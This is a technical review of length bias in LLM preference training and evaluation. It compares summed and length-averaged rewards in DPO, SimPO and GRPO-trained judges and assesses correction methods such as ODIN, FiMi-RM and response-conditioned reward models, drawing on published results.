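β matters a great deal. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SamPO for one epoch, raising β from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the average answer from 317 to 424 tokens and lowered the length-controlled win rate from 33.1% to 26.7%. A difference in scale could therefore explain SamPO's higher win rate, but not its longer answers, since a lower β made answers shorter. The way the methods weight individual tokens may explain those, or chance may, as each method had a single run on Tulu2-13B.

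The same results include a method labelled "Length-normed DPO". It adds to the margin a term that depends on the length difference and does not divide by length, so its results (13.40% and 250 tokens) are evidence about length penalties.

Lu and colleagues also separated the effect of the sum from that of the data. They took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. After DPO on the pairs with longer chosen responses, Tulu2-13B averaged 50.99 on the five benchmarks. After DPO on the other set, it averaged 40.59, far below the starting model, and its instruction-following score fell from 37.17 to 6.00. With SamPO, the averages were 50.75 and 49.73.

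SamPO prevented the drop on the second set, so the data did not make the drop inevitable, but the model was no better on these benchmarks than before training. Lu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with averaging. Averaging would probably help too, since it also removes the length term from the margin, but their main comparison shows that the two methods can produce different models.

They also tracked the implicit reward margin on a common test set during these runs. With SamPO, the margin was positive even after training on pairs with shorter chosen responses. The margin comes closer to measuring the evaluator than a win rate does, but a few pairs with large margins can make the average positive while most pairs are ranked wrongly.

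In a test of a larger model, based on Qwen1.5-72B, human annotators accepted 72.0% of its responses after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO, averaged over reading comprehension, logical reasoning and role-play. These ratings further support removing the length term, though they too cover only sampling and only the model's own responses.

### SimPO and its closest rivals

Meng and colleagues report that SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 6.4 points higher than DPO's when they started from a Mistral model with only supervised training (Base), and 5.3 points higher when they started from a finished chat model (Instruct). This comparison changes the averaging, the reference model and the target margin all at once. Their ablation is better evidence that averaging matters, because they removed only the division by length and got longer and worse text.

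Four other entries in their results allow a rough check of the effect of averaging. CPO and SimPO both work without a reference model, but CPO sums log-probabilities while SimPO averages them. SLiC-HF and RRHF both use a loss that penalises a pair only when the chosen response does not score high enough relative to the rejected one, but SLiC-HF sums and RRHF averages.

| Method | Aggregation | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, Base | Arena-Hard, Base | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, Instruct | Arena-Hard, Instruct |
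|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Sum | 9.8% | 6.9% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| SimPO | Average | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| SLiC-HF | Sum | 10.9% | 7.3% | 24.1% | 18.9% |
| RRHF | Average | 11.6% | 5.8% | 25.3% | 18.1% |

SimPO is far ahead of CPO in three of the four columns, but it also has a target margin, and CPO has an extra term that raises the likelihood of the chosen response. RRHF and SLiC-HF both have such a term, so they are a closer match. RRHF, which averages, is about a point ahead of SLiC-HF on AlpacaEval 2 and about a point behind on Arena-Hard. However, SLiC-HF's loss requires a margin between the responses, whereas RRHF's stops pushing a pair apart once the order is right, and this difference could have offset a benefit from averaging. The entries suggest that averaging helps most as part of a well-tuned loss, but they don't give a reliable estimate of its separate effect.

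SimPO's advantage over DPO does not seem to come from shorter answers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues report average lengths of 1,825 characters for SimPO and 1,837 for DPO, with length-controlled win rates of 44.7% and 40.3%. Both models' answers were slightly shorter on average than those of the model they started from, which averaged 1,899 characters.

Lu and colleagues had more mixed results with SimPO. SimPO's length-controlled win rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 31.3%, against 23.2% for DPO, but on Tulu2-13B it was only 7.8%, lower than before training. With Pythia-2.8B, a small older model, SimPO's answers in a dialogue task averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. Lu and colleagues found that many of these answers left out necessary content, yet a GPT-4 judge still preferred them to the supervised model's answers 79% of the time. SimPO's summaries of Reddit posts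 were also the shortest of any method and won only 33% of comparisons.

These very short answers look like the truncation that critics of averaging predicted, but the settings may be the cause. Meng and colleagues recommend a target margin between 0.5 and 1.5 and stress that SimPO needs careful tuning. Lu and colleagues appear to have used 1.4 for Llama-3, where SimPO did well, and 0.3 for the other models, where it mostly did badly.

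### Length-normalised DPO as a default

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open chat models, compared length-normalised DPO with ordinary DPO and SimPO. Only length-normalised DPO improved overall on the checkpoint from before preference training, so the developers tuned it further and used it for their final models. SimPO also averages, so averaging alone cannot explain the result. Combining averaging with a reference model may explain it, at least on their data. The developers chose between the methods by the overall performance of the trained models, so the comparison does not show whether the averaged implicit reward evaluated responses more accurately.

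Other developers have since adopted the method on this recommendation. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) used it for two models and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) for eight. Both studies compare datasets and keep the loss fixed, so their results cannot show what averaging contributed. *When Data is the Algorithm* describes the DPO objective as "inherently length-normalized", which is wrong for ordinary DPO because its implicit reward is a sum. The study had to select a special loss option to get the average.

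Both studies set β to 5 for nearly all their models. Averaging divides the effective β by the number of tokens, so a β of 5 corresponds to 0.01 at 500 tokens and to 0.1 at 50 tokens, which is the value Lu and colleagues used for Tulu2-13B. Switching from sum to average without the correction for mean length therefore also changes how strongly DPO keeps the model close to its reference. A fair comparison would tune β separately for each version.

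More recently, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, trained a small mathematics model partly with length-normalised DPO. They used about 18,000 preference pairs, in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen solution and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. They explain that averaging keeps the preference signal from favouring shorter or longer responses. Even so, the model's solutions grew longer on all seven benchmarks. The last two columns show how its accuracy changed under two limits on solution length.

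| Benchmark | Mean tokens before DPO | Mean tokens after DPO | Accuracy change, limit of 61,440 tokens | Accuracy change, limit of 126,976 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 27,725 | 35,506 | +3.44 | +7.71 |
| AIME 2026 | 24,219 | 32,800 | +1.87 | +9.48 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 35,037 | 42,709 | +5.73 | +9.37 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 37,825 | 44,842 | −2.27 | +7.67 |
| APEX Shortlist | 50,485 | 59,860 | −1.46 | +9.18 |
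| BeyondAIME | 39,323 | 49,517 | −4.91 | +6.62 |
| ArXivMath May 2026 | 40,908 | 65,128 | −4.69 | +4.22 |

The increases range from 19% to 59%, but they do not prove that the averaged reward favoured length. The larger model's solutions may have been more thorough, and the model could have learned to write longer ones by imitating that better reasoning. The higher accuracy under the looser limit fits this explanation. Prignano and colleagues did not train a version with summed log-ratios, so it is unknown whether that version would have written even more.

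The tighter limit reverses the verdict on four benchmarks, probably because it cut off many solutions before they reached an answer. On ArXivMath, the average solution after DPO was longer than the limit itself. Someone who saw only the results under the tighter limit might conclude that length-normalised DPO had damaged the model's mathematics, although the evaluator and the model were the same in both tests. (The two sets of tests also differed in how many solutions the model generated in parallel, but this is unlikely to account for such large differences.)

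### Testing the implicit reward as an evaluator

A model trained with DPO or SimPO both writes and evaluates responses, and it can be good at one and bad at the other. To test it as an evaluator, researchers can give it existing pairs of responses and check how often its implicit reward ranks the preferred one higher. The model generates no text in this test, so length limits and the judge's taste do not affect the result.

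Meng and colleagues report that after ordinary DPO, only about half of the training pairs had a higher average log-probability for the chosen response than for the rejected one, which is no better than guessing. They also report that SimPO ranks held-out pairs by likelihood more accurately than DPO.

However, average log-probability is SimPO's reward, not DPO's. Suppose training raises a chosen response's average log-probability from −1.5 to −1.2 and leaves the rejected response's at −1.0. The chosen response still has the lower average, so the pair is misranked by SimPO's measure. DPO's measure ranks it correctly, since the average log-ratio is +0.3 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. The finding therefore shows that DPO does not train a model to rank responses by average log-probability. It does not show how accurate DPO's implicit reward is, or whether averaging the log-ratios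 would make it more accurate.

A direct experiment would train one model with summed log-ratios and one with averaged log-ratios on the same preference data, tuning β for each. Researchers would then score held-out pairs with each model, once with the sum and once with the average. Comparing the four sets of scores would show whether any improvement comes from training with the average or from dividing the finished score by length. If dividing afterwards worked as well, developers could correct an existing DPO model without retraining it.

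The researchers would also need to split the accuracy figures by whether the longer or the shorter response is better, as Zhao and colleagues did for reward models. Suppose the longer response is better in 60 of 100 held-out pairs. The sum-trained model ranks 54 of those 60 correctly but only 16 of the other 40, while the average-trained model gets 42 and 28 right. Both are 70% accurate overall, but only the sum-trained model does much better when the longer response is preferred. If the proportions were reversed, with the shorter response better in 60 pairs, the sum-trained model's accuracy would drop to 60% and the average-trained model's would stay at 70%.

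## Averaging the loss over tokens when training judges that reason

Developers now often use reinforcement learning to train judges that reason before giving a verdict. The judge writes several assessments of the same responses, and training makes the assessments that end in the right verdict more likely. Developers must also choose how to average the loss over the tokens in these assessments.

Length here means the length of the judge's own output, not of the text it scores, and the two can differ widely. A judge might write 1,000 tokens about two one-line answers to a hard mathematics problem, but only 100 about two long essays if one is plainly off topic. Averaging the loss changes how strongly each token affects training but, unlike averaging token rewards, does not change how the score is calculated.

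### Two ways to average

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several outputs for the same prompt. *MR. Judge* (2025), for example, applies it to a judge for prompts with images, and bases 90% of the reward on picking the right response and 10% on the output format. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

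If two of four assessments reach the right verdict (reward 1) and two do not (reward 0), the correct assessments have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Every token in an assessment shares its advantage, so training raises the probabilities of tokens in the correct assessments and lowers those of tokens in the others.

The original GRPO averages the loss within each sequence and then across sequences. DAPO, a variant from 2025, averages over all tokens in the group at once:

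sequence average = (1/G) × Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) × Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

token average = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

Here G is the number of outputs, Tᵢ is the length of output i, N is the total number of tokens and ℓᵢₜ is the loss on one token. For a group with one 100-token output and one 1,000-token output, the weights are:

| Share of the total weight | Sequence average | Token average |
|---|---|---|
| Each token of the 100-token output | 0.5% | 0.09% |
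| Each token of the 1,000-token output | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| The whole 100-token output | 50% | 9.1% |
| The whole 1,000-token output | 50% | 90.9% |

With the sequence average, a verdict that follows 1,000 tokens of reasoning has a tenth of the direct influence of one that follows 100.

### The case against dividing by each output's length

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that the sequence average encourages long wrong answers. It weakens both the per-token reward for long right answers and the per-token penalty for long wrong ones, so the model learns to be brief when it is right and lengthy when it is wrong. They studied models that solve mathematics problems, but the loss is the same for a judge.

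The gradient of an output's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so dividing that sum by the output's length has the same effect as dividing the advantage by length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 then counts as −0.01 if it has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000, so the model is penalised less for a wrong answer when it is longer. This happens even though both outputs in the table have the same total weight under the sequence average.

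Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO, which divides every output's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation. The token average also gives all tokens in a group equal weight, but its divisor changes from group to group.

To test the remedy, Liu and colleagues trained a small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics questions, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer in both runs as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and led to much shorter wrong answers on five benchmarks. The paper plots these results as curves without exact figures, and because Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the division by length.

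Their exact figures come from a different comparison, between DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from it. On 500 mathematics questions, the average wrong answer grew from 1,039 to 8,206 characters and the average right answer from 621 to 4,965. Both grew about eightfold, whereas the argument predicts that wrong answers grow faster. This does not refute the argument, because R1-Zero solves harder questions than the base model does, and those probably need longer solutions.

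The practice is common outside GRPO too. Liu and colleagues inspected five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula does not include this division.

### Does the bias always lengthen outputs?

Some later work fits the idea that outputs grow longer because the penalty on wrong answers is diluted. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used right answers alone.

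The same mechanism can shorten outputs. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a vision model that should list many objects in crowded images. Early in training, its shorter outputs were more likely to have a positive advantage, so dividing by length pushed it towards listing too few objects. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO came to give almost empty responses, but this may have been because the reward did not require reasoning.

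According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), a model drifts towards short outputs when it is mostly right and towards long ones when it is mostly wrong. The paper describes the effect as minor in GRPO, where the contributions of right and wrong outputs roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a variant that works with the probabilities of whole sequences.

*Cliff* (2026) disputes that the bias exists and derives that GRPO lengthens outputs only when right answers are longer than wrong ones. However, that result comes from adding up the advantages of all tokens with equal weight. If each output's sum is first divided by its length, the total is zero whatever the lengths. The derivation therefore seems to describe the token average or Dr. GRPO better than the sequence average that Liu and colleagues criticise.

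### Which average gives more accurate models

*Part I* (2025) compared common reinforcement learning techniques and found that the token average worked better for the base version of Qwen3-8B, while the sequence average worked better on most datasets for the instruction-tuned version.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also found in *Balanced Aggregation* that the better choice depends on the model. They criticise the token average because, in a group with a right answer of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 1,000, it gives the push against the wrong answer ten times the weight of the push towards the right one. Their alternative averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each set. The table shows mean accuracy over six mathematics and coding benchmarks, first at its peak and then at the end of training.

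| Model and training data | Sequence average | Token average | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8%, 34.5% | 36.0%, 33.6% | 36.3%, 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5%, 44.8% | 48.8%, 43.6% | 49.3%, 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1%, 31.7% | 35.4%, 32.9% | 34.2%, 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1%, 46.1% | 48.4%, 43.5% | 48.8%, 46.4% |

The token average reached a higher peak accuracy in three of the four settings, but the sequence average finished ahead in three. Many of the gaps are under a point and could be noise. However, accuracy fell further from its peak with the token average in every setting.

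Huang and colleagues call the imbalance between right and wrong outputs a bias. But Liu and colleagues' derivation shows that equal weight per token makes the expected update point towards higher reward, so the imbalance may cause harm by making individual updates erratic. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between models to their output lengths. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's outputs varied more in length, which makes the sequence average's unequal token weights more harmful. Qwen3-1.7B had a larger gap between the lengths of right and wrong outputs, which makes the token average less stable.

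Equal token weights do not keep outputs short either. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the token average and no length penalty. The model scored 19.5% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with outputs of over 12,000 tokens. Adding a length penalty to the reward raised the score to 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens. But on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the version without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best penalised one.

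A biased update can still improve a model if its direction is roughly right. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, constructed a case in which dividing by length lowers accuracy. A model gives a wrong answer of 100 steps 10% of the time, a right answer of one step 10% of the time and a right answer of 100 steps 80% of the time. Dividing by length makes the one-step answer count a hundred times as much as the longer right answer. The update shifts probability to the one-step answer, mostly from the longer right answer, but the wrong answer also gains a little, so accuracy falls.

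In this example, the harm appears only if the longer answers are more than about 33 times as long as the short one. Schwab also proves that the harm requires lengths to vary among the right answers or among the wrong ones; a difference in average length between the two groups is not enough. In a simulated training run, the length-normalised model lost reward at first, then recovered and overtook the model trained without the division. The example therefore proves only that harm is possible.

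### What this means for judges

No published study appears to train the same judge with both averages and compare its accuracy or length bias. Papers on judges often do not make clear which average they used. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), for instance, trained judges using GRPO and the verl library. In 2025, Liu and colleagues found that verl's PPO loss divided by each response's length, but a year later Huang and colleagues described the token average as its default.

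Existing results concern how much judges write. The judges in *JudgeLRM* (2025) wrote more as training went on, and the 7-billion-parameter model wrote more than the 3-billion-parameter one. Adding a small reward for reasoning longer than 120 tokens lowered performance by about 3%, so the extra length was not useful in itself.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used DAPO to train a judge that predicts which of two research ideas will work better. Late in training, at around 23,000 steps, the outputs suddenly became much longer and the reward collapsed. The outputs then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for a verdict in the required format, and the reward recovered. Averaging the loss over tokens, as DAPO does, evidently did not keep the length stable. The judge's reward was also about the same without any reasoning, which suggests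 that the length of its reasoning had little to do with the quality of its verdicts.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little effect on length bias. When a judge compares two responses, it writes one output about both, and the advantage depends on whether the verdict is right. Dividing by the length of that output changes how much the comparison counts in training, but does not favour the longer or the shorter response. There could be an indirect effect if a judge writes more about long responses. The sequence average would then give each token of those assessments less weight, and the judge may learn to assess long responses less accurately, though not necessarily to score them too high or too low.

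Developers don't have to average every part of the loss over tokens. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) applies its reinforcement learning loss only at the position of the verdict, so adding reasoning tokens does not reduce that loss's weight. The model still learns its reasoning from ordinary fine-tuning on selected examples, and developers still have to choose how to average the fine-tuning loss.

A direct test would be to train two judges on the same data, changing only how the loss is averaged, and compare their verdicts on pairs in which length and correctness conflict. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) offers suitable pairs. Some set a correct short chain of reasoning against an incorrect long one, and others do the reverse.

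### Verifiers that predict at every token

A verifier is an evaluator that predicts whether a solution is correct. Some verifiers make a prediction at every token, and training compares each prediction with the final outcome. Here the loss terms do come from the solution being assessed, so its length matters directly. If a correct solution has 100 tokens and a wrong one has 1,000, 91% of the terms in the token average come from the wrong one. A verifier that could not distinguish the two solutions would minimise its loss by predicting a 9% chance of success at every token. With the sequence average, it would predict 50%.

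The sequence average's apparent advantage in this arithmetic depends on the verifier being unable to detect a token's position. Both solutions have a 50th token, so without other information the right prediction there is 50%, which is what the token average produces. The sequence average gives the short solution's token ten times the weight of the long solution's, so it produces 91%, which is far too optimistic. Beyond the 100th token only the wrong solution remains, so under either average the verifier learns that long solutions are wrong.

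*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) measured a bias of this kind in a critic, a model that predicts the eventual reward while another model is writing. Across 16,384 responses, longer ones were correct less often, but the critic's scores also fell with length when correctness was the same. Among correct responses, the average score fell from 0.92 for the shortest to 0.61 for the longest that finished within the length limit. When the researchers used the uncorrected score as a reward, the trained model's responses became 35% shorter. The measurements do not show whether how the critic's loss was averaged contributed to the bias, because the real link between length and correctness in its training data could have produced the bias under either averaging method.

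## How other ways of removing length compare

Dividing by length fixes the size of the correction in advance, since a text twice as long always has its total divided by twice as much. Most researchers who study length bias in reward models instead estimate the effect of length from data and train it out, or change the training data so that length no longer predicts the label. None of the main studies of these methods appears to use a length-normalised evaluator as a baseline, probably because an ordinary reward model gives one score per response and has no sum to divide.

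### ODIN: separate outputs for quality and length

Much of the newer work builds on ODIN, a method that Chen, Zhu and colleagues published in 2024. An ODIN reward model has two output layers, or heads, on top of the same language model. The sum of the two must predict the preferences, while extra terms in the loss push the effect of length into one of them:

loss = −log σ(q_chosen + h_chosen − q_rejected − h_rejected) + λ × (|ρ(q, length)| − ρ(h, length))

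Here q is the output of the quality head, h is the output of the length head, ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of responses and λ sets the strength of the correction. If annotators slightly favour longer responses, the length head can account for that preference, so the quality head does not have to. Developers then discard the length head and use q alone as the reward.

A Pearson correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so it can be zero even when the reward depends on length. For example, responses of 50, 100 and 150 tokens might have average rewards of 0, 1 and 0. This may happen in practice. When Zhao and colleagues used an ODIN model to pick the best of several responses, it mostly moved the choice from long responses to medium ones and did little to favour short ones.

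Causal regularisation, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids the straight-line assumption. It groups responses by length and penalises the reward model if its internal representations are distributed differently from group to group. If good responses are more common in some groups than in others, the penalty would remove part of that difference too.

### FiMi-RM: fitting a curve to the bias

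Zhao and colleagues designed FiMi-RM to remove a length effect of any shape. They first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. Then they train a tiny network of about 6,400 parameters, which receives only the length of a response and learns to predict its reward. In the last stage, the reward model trains on preferences again with an added penalty:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + |ρ(reward, reward predicted from length)|

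The two networks take turns, eight steps each, so the small one can keep fitting whatever dependence on length remains.

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, trained on 30,000 pairs from HH, Anthropic's dataset of dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and tested on another 5,000. The length penalty in the table subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. The last column is the unweighted mean of the two before it. An evaluator that always chose the longer response would score 50% on that mean.

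| Base model and method | All pairs | Longer response preferred | Shorter response preferred | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 70.14% | 80.72% | 56.88% | 68.80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 70.45% | 79.76% | 59.01% | 69.39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 70.08% | 78.61% | 59.50% | 69.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.75% | 73.60% | 65.70% | 69.65% |
| Gemma2-9B, uncorrected | 66.42% | 80.86% | 47.63% | 64.25% |
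| Gemma2-9B, length penalty | 67.31% | 79.41% | 51.81% | 65.61% |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 67.81% | 76.81% | 56.69% | 66.75% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.34% | 69.07% | 66.38% | 67.73% |

FiMi-RM lost accuracy where the longer response is better, by 7 points on Qwen and 12 on Gemma. Zhao and colleagues argue that its judgment did not get worse, because the uncorrected model got many of those pairs right only by favouring length. The last column mostly supports them. It rises by 3.5 points on Gemma, which is unlikely to be chance, but by only 0.9 on Qwen, which could be noise with 5,000 pairs. So on Qwen, FiMi-RM mainly replaced one set of mistakes with another. That can still be worthwhile if developers use the evaluator to train a language model, which could otherwise raise its reward simply by writing more.

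About 349 of FiMi-RM's 938 training steps updated only the small network, so its reward model learned from roughly 63% of the data that the uncorrected one did. This made training a quarter faster but may have reduced the model's accuracy.

The corrected reward models were better at choosing among responses. When Zhao and colleagues used them to pick the best of eight, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 68.3% to 72.6% with Qwen and from 62.9% to 66.7% with Gemma.

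One of their experiments comes close to combining a corrected evaluator with length normalisation. They had each Qwen reward model relabel a set of preference pairs, then trained a language model on the new labels with SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens. Answers averaged 711 characters with labels from the uncorrected reward model and 549 with labels from FiMi-RM. The length-controlled win rate rose slightly, from 53.7% to 55.0%. Averaging in the language model's loss therefore did not cancel the length bias of the evaluator that supplied the labels.

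### Is the effect of length a straight line?

Dividing a score by length removes the influence of length only if the score grows in proportion to it. But in the curve that FiMi-RM fitted for Qwen2.5-7B, the reward rose steeply and almost in a straight line only up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that the curve was much flatter, and in some places it fell slightly.

Suppose the typical reward rises by 0.02 per token, reaches 2 at 100 tokens and then stays level. Dividing by length gives 0.02 at both 50 and 100 tokens, as intended, but 0.01 at 200 and 0.005 at 400. A model that scored 200-token and 400-token responses equally would now score the shorter one higher. Subtracting 0.02 per token has the same fault, because it gives 0 at 100 tokens and −2 at 200.

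The curve is limited evidence, however, because it pools responses to different prompts and so mixes length bias with real differences in quality. Very short answers, for example, may often be less helpful. The curve also describes a reward model with a single output, and an evaluator trained from the start on averaged token rewards might have a different one. It has no bearing on whether translation errors are proportional to length, which is the assumption behind error density.

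Zhao and colleagues conclude that a correction needs to be non-linear, but their comparison of fitting methods gives this only weak support. They replaced the small network with several alternatives and again picked the best of eight responses:

| Model of the length effect | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Network used in FiMi-RM | 72.59% | 543 |
| Straight line | 71.67% | 501 |
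| Multilayer perceptron | 71.35% | 550 |
| Convolutional network | 71.15% | 516 |
| Polynomial | 67.11% | 722 |

The straight line came within a point of the full method and beat two more flexible networks, though with 805 prompts, gaps this small are within the noise. The polynomial did worse than no correction, so flexibility alone does not help.

The straight-line version needs no fitting, because multiplying length by a constant or adding a constant to it does not change the size of its correlation with the reward. The method therefore amounts to penalising the correlation between reward and length, much as ODIN does for its quality head. This seems to be nearly enough for dialogue answers that are mostly under 300 tokens. Division would do the most harm on longer texts, where the fitted curve is flat and Zhao and colleagues had little data.

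### Response-conditioned training: making length an instruction

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) object to removing the effect of length altogether, because some prompts ask for a short or long answer. They train the reward model to judge length against an explicit instruction.

An ordinary preference pair has one prompt and two responses. Cai and colleagues add pairs with one response and two prompts. If the chosen response has 150 words, they add "Answer the following instruction using 100 words or less" to the prompt and train the model to score the response lower than with the original prompt. If the rejected response has 80 words, it satisfies the same instruction, so the model learns to score it higher with the instruction than without it:

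loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x_violated, y_chosen)) − λ log σ(r(x_satisfied, y_rejected) − r(x, y_rejected))

Here x is the original prompt, x_violated is that prompt with an instruction that the response breaks, and x_satisfied is the prompt with an instruction that the response follows. The model trains on these pairs and the ordinary ones.

It is not obvious why this should reduce length bias. If a reward model adds a bonus for length regardless of the prompt, the bonus is the same on both sides of each new comparison and cancels. The new pairs therefore do not directly remove the bonus, and the ordinary pairs still encourage it. Cai and colleagues suggest that once a model has learned to recognise length as something a prompt can specify, it stops using length as a hidden sign of quality. This explanation is plausible, but they do not test it separately from the method's results.

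They show that the uncorrected models depended little on the prompt. When they replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt", the reward models picked the same response as before in 88% to 92% of pairs. One model, built on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, was right in 95.5% of pairs where the chosen response was much longer and 9.1% where it was much shorter, although the second figure seems to rest on only eleven pairs.

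For the main test, they used GPT-4o to rewrite each pair of responses twice, once so that the better response was longer and once so that it was shorter. Always choosing the longer response would therefore score 50%. Twenty volunteers judged ten pairs each and agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time. The table shows accuracy after training on each of two datasets, OpenAssistant and HH. The test pairs come from OpenAssistant in both cases.

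| Base model (instruction-tuned) | Training data | Uncorrected | ODIN | Response-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | OpenAssistant | 60.75% | 63.56% | 71.47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OpenAssistant | 59.31% | 67.55% | 73.07% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenAssistant | 55.59% | 60.90% | 72.44% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | HH | 58.65% | 59.62% | 61.22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HH | 62.50% | 65.06% | 65.38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HH | 63.14% | 64.10% | 69.23% |

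The gains over the uncorrected model depend heavily on the data. They are 11 to 17 points when the training and test data come from the same source, but only 3 to 6 points after training on HH. The lead over ODIN on Qwen2.5-7B also falls, from 5.5 points to 0.3.

Both kinds of added pair are necessary. With only one kind, accuracy for Qwen2-1.5B fell to between 57.7% and 59.3%, below the uncorrected model's accuracy. These reward models had learned to raise or lower the score whenever a prompt contained a length instruction, whatever the instruction was.

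The response-conditioned method assumes no particular shape for the length effect. Cai and colleagues report only combined accuracy on the rewritten pairs, so the corrected model could have lost accuracy where the longer response is better, as FiMi-RM did, while gaining more elsewhere. But the method also teaches the reward model to judge whether a response obeys a length instruction, which the other methods do not aim to do. When two responses had the same content and only one obeyed the instruction, the uncorrected models were right about half the time and the response-conditioned models 85% to 93% of the time.

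### Counterfactual pairs: changing length and content separately

In their causal study of reward models, Kim and colleagues change the data but not the loss. They use GPT-4o-mini to make two kinds of altered response. One kind keeps the content and changes the length, for instance by deleting filler or repeating sentences. The other keeps the length and damages the content, for instance by removing details or replacing facts.

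Kim and colleagues began with 50,000 pairs from RLHFlow, a large collection of preference data, choosing only pairs in which the preferred response was longer. They then used an existing reward model to rescore versions of each pair in which they had changed the length of one response. If the model's preference reversed in more than half of these comparisons, they counted the original preference as biased. By this measure, 47% of the original preferences were biased.

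Kim and colleagues built the new training pairs from the biased cases. If the model preferred a long response A to a short response B, but preferred B once A had been cut to B's length, they trained on the shortened A and B, with B as the winner. They also trained the model to prefer an intact response to a damaged one of equal length. In total they produced about 412,000 pairs.

The reversed labels are the weakest part of this design, because they come from the reward model's own scores and no person checked whether B was better than the shortened A. The original labels favoured the longer response in every selected pair, so many of the new labels contradict them. Some of the original labels were surely wrong because of length, but the reward model may also have reversed its preference because the shortened text was clumsy or had lost something useful.

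Kim and colleagues tested the result on models with 3 billion parameters. On Chatbot Arena conversations in which people preferred a much shorter response, the accuracy of their main reward model rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, about what guessing would achieve. They describe this as a substantial reduction in length bias without loss of general performance. Length bias did fall substantially, but general performance was close to chance both before and after. The average on the original RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%, rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. On RewardBench 2, where the evaluator must pick the best of four responses and guessing scores 25%, it rose from 25.0% to 27.6%.

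On RewardBench, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, while accuracy on safety questions rose from 33.4% to 52.9%. This suggests that the evaluator stopped using length and had little else to judge by, if the better response tends to be longer in chat and shorter in safety, where it is often a refusal. Both the corrected and uncorrected models were near chance overall, so these experiments cannot show whether the method preserves accuracy in a good evaluator. Kim and colleagues do not report results for pairs in which people preferred the longer response.

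The trained language models look much better than the evaluator. After PPO with the corrected reward model, the length-controlled win rate was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for the uncorrected one, and the average length fell from 2,048 to 1,118. Brevity cannot explain the whole gain in win rate, because a model trained with ODIN wrote even shorter answers and won only 12.2%. The reward model may have judged the language model's own responses more accurately than those in the benchmarks.

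### CoLD: correcting the scores of reasoning steps

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, deal with process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution instead of the whole. They lengthened steps by duplicating text or rewriting them more wordily, without changing the logic, and found that the same evaluator gave the longer versions higher scores. Their corrected score is:

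corrected score = r × s − c × s − α × length

Here r is the ordinary score, between 0 and 1. The factor s, also between 0 and 1, comes from a second network called the bias estimator, which receives the step with random noise added so that its meaning is harder to recover. The constants c and α set the strength of the correction.

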